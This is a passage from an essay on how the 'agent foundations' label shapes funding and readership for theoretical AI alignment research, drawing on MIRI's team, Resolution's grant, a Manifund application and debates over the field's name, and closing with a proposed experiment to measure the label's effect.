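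By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public and trying to mobilise a response.

### The team returns under the same name

In 2026, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would be working with Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, the non-profit that grew partly out of Timaeus. They plan to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. Their first projects include a theory of concepts that builds on Eisenstat's condensation, a study of trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. Hänni is probably the Kaarel who argued on LessWrong that asking for a "theory of agents" already assumes a wrong answer.

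Resolution has far more money than the team had sought. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving will provide $108 million, and another $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing power. The grant supports the whole organisation, including its research on singular learning theory and its attempt to automate part of alignment research, so it would be wrong to count the full $160 million as funding for agent foundations or any other single line of research.

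Gillen says that the team's joining Resolution should not count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. He hopes AI will speed up the team's research but isn't sure how much it will help. He had worried that Resolution's interest in automation might contribute to more capable AI systems, though his best guess is that it will avoid that kind of research. Researchers can get funding under an umbrella without committing to everything it promises, although the Dutch nanotechnologists found that funders may later ask for more.

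### Other sources of money

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the Alignment Project, which Resolution puts at £30 million. The project offered up to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, but applications have closed and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. AISI presents aligned AI as a condition for medical breakthroughs, sustainable energy and a solution to the global housing crisis, which attaches the word "alignment" to the kind of large public promise that Rip and Voß describe.

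OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the same project to support independent research and "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". Someone working on natural latents or the geometry of learning could use that phrase in an application without mentioning agent foundations.

The four lines also have quite different patrons and readers.

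| Research line | Examples of who has paid for it | Where its researchers find readers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum |
| Selection theorems | Google DeepMind as an employer, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | LessWrong and machine learning conferences |
| Active inference | Universities, the company VERSES | Mostly neuroscience and related sciences |
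| Singular learning theory | Coefficient Giving, through Resolution | The Alignment Forum, machine learning conferences and statistics |

These examples are not a full account of anyone's budget, but they show that research doesn't have to count as agent foundations to get funded.

### People who sort by the label

On Manifund, a website where people apply for grants in public, Thane Ruthenis asked for money to develop world models that people could read and understand like a large computer program. He wants these models to contain useful knowledge, perhaps including solutions to alignment, without having to deal with agents. He contrasts his plan with research that starts from something so abstract that it never reaches a practical result, such as "some of the agent-foundations agendas". He also contrasts it with research that starts from something so concrete that its results never extend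 to superintelligent AI, such as some of the work on today's leading language models.

Later in the same application, Ruthenis says that the "agent-foundations space" offers few recognisable honours, then lists his prizes from two alignment contests. The first of his three subproblems is the one that natural abstractions researchers are working on, and he gives John Wentworth as a reference. He therefore places himself outside agent foundations to explain what is new about his plan, but draws on his standing within the field to show that he is qualified. This is close to what Tyndall did, and it needn't be insincere either, since the project does begin with theory and Ruthenis does want a shorter route from theory to something usable.

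Ruthenis said that $40,000 would support him for a year, but that he could use up to $200,000 because he also wanted some savings and hoped to move to the United States. Thomas Larsen, who could distribute money through the funding site, gave him $40,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended another $50,000. Larsen thought the project would probably fail, but that it was cheap and neglected, and would be important if it worked. Ruthenis's posts had also impressed him, and he guessed that most grantmakers would find this kind of project hard to assess. Another donor, Caleb Biddulph, was somewhat sceptical of theory compared with experiments, but gave money because he liked the idea of a world model with no agent in it. Neither Larsen nor Biddulph gave the project's membership in agent foundations as a reason for or against funding it. Biddulph's doubt about theory would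 have counted against the project under any accurate description, whether or not it was called agent foundations.

The label mattered more in an argument about MIRI's change of strategy. One commenter said that MIRI had enough money to keep funding technical research but had chosen not to. The commenter thought this choice should be taken seriously in any discussion of other neglected approaches to AI safety, because MIRI's leaders had so much experience. Another agreed that the research MIRI used to fund probably wouldn't yield much, but refused to extend this judgment to "all agent foundations everywhere". They were still optimistic about several approaches, including natural abstractions and singular learning theory.

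This exchange suggests how the name could affect funding. MIRI's leaders had reached a judgment about one team and its type of research. A funder who uses "agent foundations" in the broad sense might apply that judgment to singular learning theory, which differs in its methods, researchers and kind of evidence. The second commenter noticed this danger only because they knew the lines of research well enough to tell them apart, and someone with 50 applications to read might miss it.

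The agent foundations label can also make people expect little of a research line until evidence changes their minds. Another LessWrong commenter, usually a critic of agent foundations, wanted Wentworth's research funded as an exception because the natural abstraction hypothesis seemed to hold, at least partly, for existing AI systems. The commenter cited an experiment in which different networks were said to represent even unfamiliar data in similar ways. The person they were arguing with, who doubted that untested mathematics was much use for understanding real AI, replied that the post on this experiment had no proper account of its methods or analysis of its results. That complaint about the evidence is fair, but the first commenter was at least willing to judge Wentworth's research by its results despite the label.

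In the same discussion, someone else said people often dismiss research that doesn't directly involve language models, without finding out what it is meant to achieve. Theorists would face that prejudice whatever they called themselves.

### A name for outsiders

In 2023 three researchers, including Nora Ammann, discussed how to strengthen the field. One asked whether the name "Agent Foundations" was cursed and listed some alternatives he had heard: "what are minds", "what are agents", "mathematical alignment" and "agent mechanics".

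The alternative names suggest different boundaries for the field. "What are agents" would make the question test the rule for membership, and singular learning theory would do badly on it. "What are minds" would suit natural abstractions better, since a mind can form concepts without pursuing a goal. "Mathematical alignment" drops agents and combines rigor with relevance. Most of singular learning theory's safety research would fit under that name, but "Embedded Agents" might not, because it contains so little mathematics. "Agent mechanics" sounds like the physics of agency that Jan Kulveit hopes to get from active inference. Changing the name to reach new people could therefore also change who in the field feels they belong.

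Another of the three wondered whether agency was the right starting point. He suggested explaining the basic problems of alignment to academics and letting them decide whether a theory of agents was a good way to approach those problems. Someone from information theory might choose a different approach.

He also didn't think there was a good introduction making a common-sense case that basic research on agency could reduce the risks from powerful AI, especially one respectable enough for an academic to use in justifying a research project. This affects funding as well as readership, because a professor who applies for a grant has to explain the project to people who have never heard of LessWrong, and a new name wouldn't provide that explanation.

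The gap doesn't seem to have fully closed. In his 2026 announcement, Gillen still recommends *Embedded Agency*, along with the papers in MIRI's technical agenda, as the best way to understand why his team chose its directions. *Embedded Agency* is very readable, but it is a set of illustrated problems from 2018 and predates most of the theorems that might persuade an outsider that the subject is making progress.

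Gillen also offers two reasons to care about the research. One is the danger that AI will cause human extinction. The other is curiosity about its questions, many of which philosophers, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied. An appeal to curiosity could attract academics who find talk of extinction implausible or off-putting. Gillen also thinks curiosity matters within the field, because researchers without it may drift away from the confusions they most need to resolve.

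The three researchers in 2023 had similar ideas about persuading academics. One said that money won't persuade them, and that they need to see a problem as tractable, interesting and, above all, solvable with the methods they have spent years learning. If that is right, a statistician will care less about the name of the field than about whether it contains a statistics problem. Daniel Murfet, who brought singular learning theory into alignment, came up as an example of someone fairly easy to approach, because his subject was already close or he was already interested.

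The same researcher wanted newcomers to care about alignment itself. He had seen people use "alignment" as a vague buzzword for whatever they already wanted to study. Umbrella terms succeed partly because they make this easy. In nanotechnology, for example, scientists could keep much of their existing research and describe it differently to funders. A very broad definition of agent foundations will attract allies in the same way, but it will also make it harder to tell which of them are working on alignment.

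In their discussion, one of them also proposed sending junior alignment researchers to work with senior academics, the reverse of MATS, a programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor junior ones. He called the idea "Anti-MATS". People who only glanced at a sidebar thought that someone in the discussion opposed MATS, so he changed the heading to "Reverse MATS" and left the proposal the same. A label can easily mislead readers who skim, as busy grantmakers and conference reviewers sometimes have to, but anyone who read the proposal would have understood it under either name.

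ILIAD's organisers named singular learning theory and agent foundations as separate subjects at their conference for theoretical alignment researchers. Resolution similarly has an agent foundations team alongside researchers who came from Timaeus. People at each place can talk to each other regularly without treating one subject as part of the other. The more specific name is also more useful to someone who wants to hear about singular learning theory.

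### Whether the name makes the difference

These grants can't be used to measure how much the label affects funding. Ruthenis received $90,000 from Larsen and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while Coefficient Giving promised Resolution up to $160 million, nearly 1,800 times as much. The difference would be enormous even if both had used the same label, because Ruthenis is one person who needed little computing power and Resolution is a large organisation with plans for many researchers and a great deal of computing.

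Comparing the four lines has similar problems, because funders might respond to differences other than the label. Singular learning theory gives researchers something to measure in existing networks, which most of MIRI's old agenda doesn't. Active inference has decades of neuroscience behind it. The lines also reached funders at different times, and Resolution made its plans to automate research after MIRI had let its team go.

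The history of MIRI's team is the closest to a comparison in which the name stays the same. Garrabrant and Demski worked on agent foundations there until the team closed, and they have since joined a team with the same name and a similar purpose. Gillen thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying it, much as MIRI's leaders do. MIRI treated this view as a reason to stop, while another institution was willing to take the researchers on. The name can't explain that difference because both teams had it. It might still have lengthened or shortened the months of searching in between, but one team's history can't settle that.

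Lists of successful grants would be a poor substitute for an experiment. Suppose 100 people apply as agent foundations researchers and 20 as learning theorists, and ten from each group get money. A list of grants would show equal numbers, although half of the learning theorists succeeded and only a tenth of the agent foundations researchers. To compare the labels, a study would need the rejected applications too, and it would have to allow for applicants choosing their words to suit the funder. If a funder dislikes abstract theory, the most skilful applicants may avoid the phrase "agent foundations", and those who still use it will then do worse partly because they are less skilful.

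A better test would give evaluators the same proposal under different names. The paper by Elliott and colleagues on how reinforcement learning favours simple policies would be a good basis for a short proposal, because it could honestly be called agent foundations, singular learning theory or reinforcement learning theory. An experimenter would randomly choose one of these names for each evaluator and ask whether they would fund the proposal. A consistent difference in answers between the names would be an effect of the name.

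Such an experiment would need a lot of evaluators. If they would fund 20% of proposals under one name and 30% under another, the experimenter would need about 290 judgments under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There may not be that many people who regularly judge grants in alignment theory. Asking each person to judge several proposals would help, as long as nobody saw the same proposal under two names.

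Testing more than one audience would also be important. "Agent foundations" might reassure an evaluator who admires MIRI's work, put off one who thinks that work failed, and mean nothing to a professor of statistics. The average effect across all three could be close to zero even if the name strongly affected the first two. A funder could run a version of this experiment cheaply by having some of its reviewers read applications with the field's name removed.

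There are no data of this kind for any of the four lines of research, so the size and direction of the label's effect are unknown. The label most plausibly matters when a reader has little other information, such as when first looking through a pile of applications or judging a whole field by what happened at MIRI. Larsen and Biddulph had read Ruthenis's work or talked to him, and their reasons were about him and his project.
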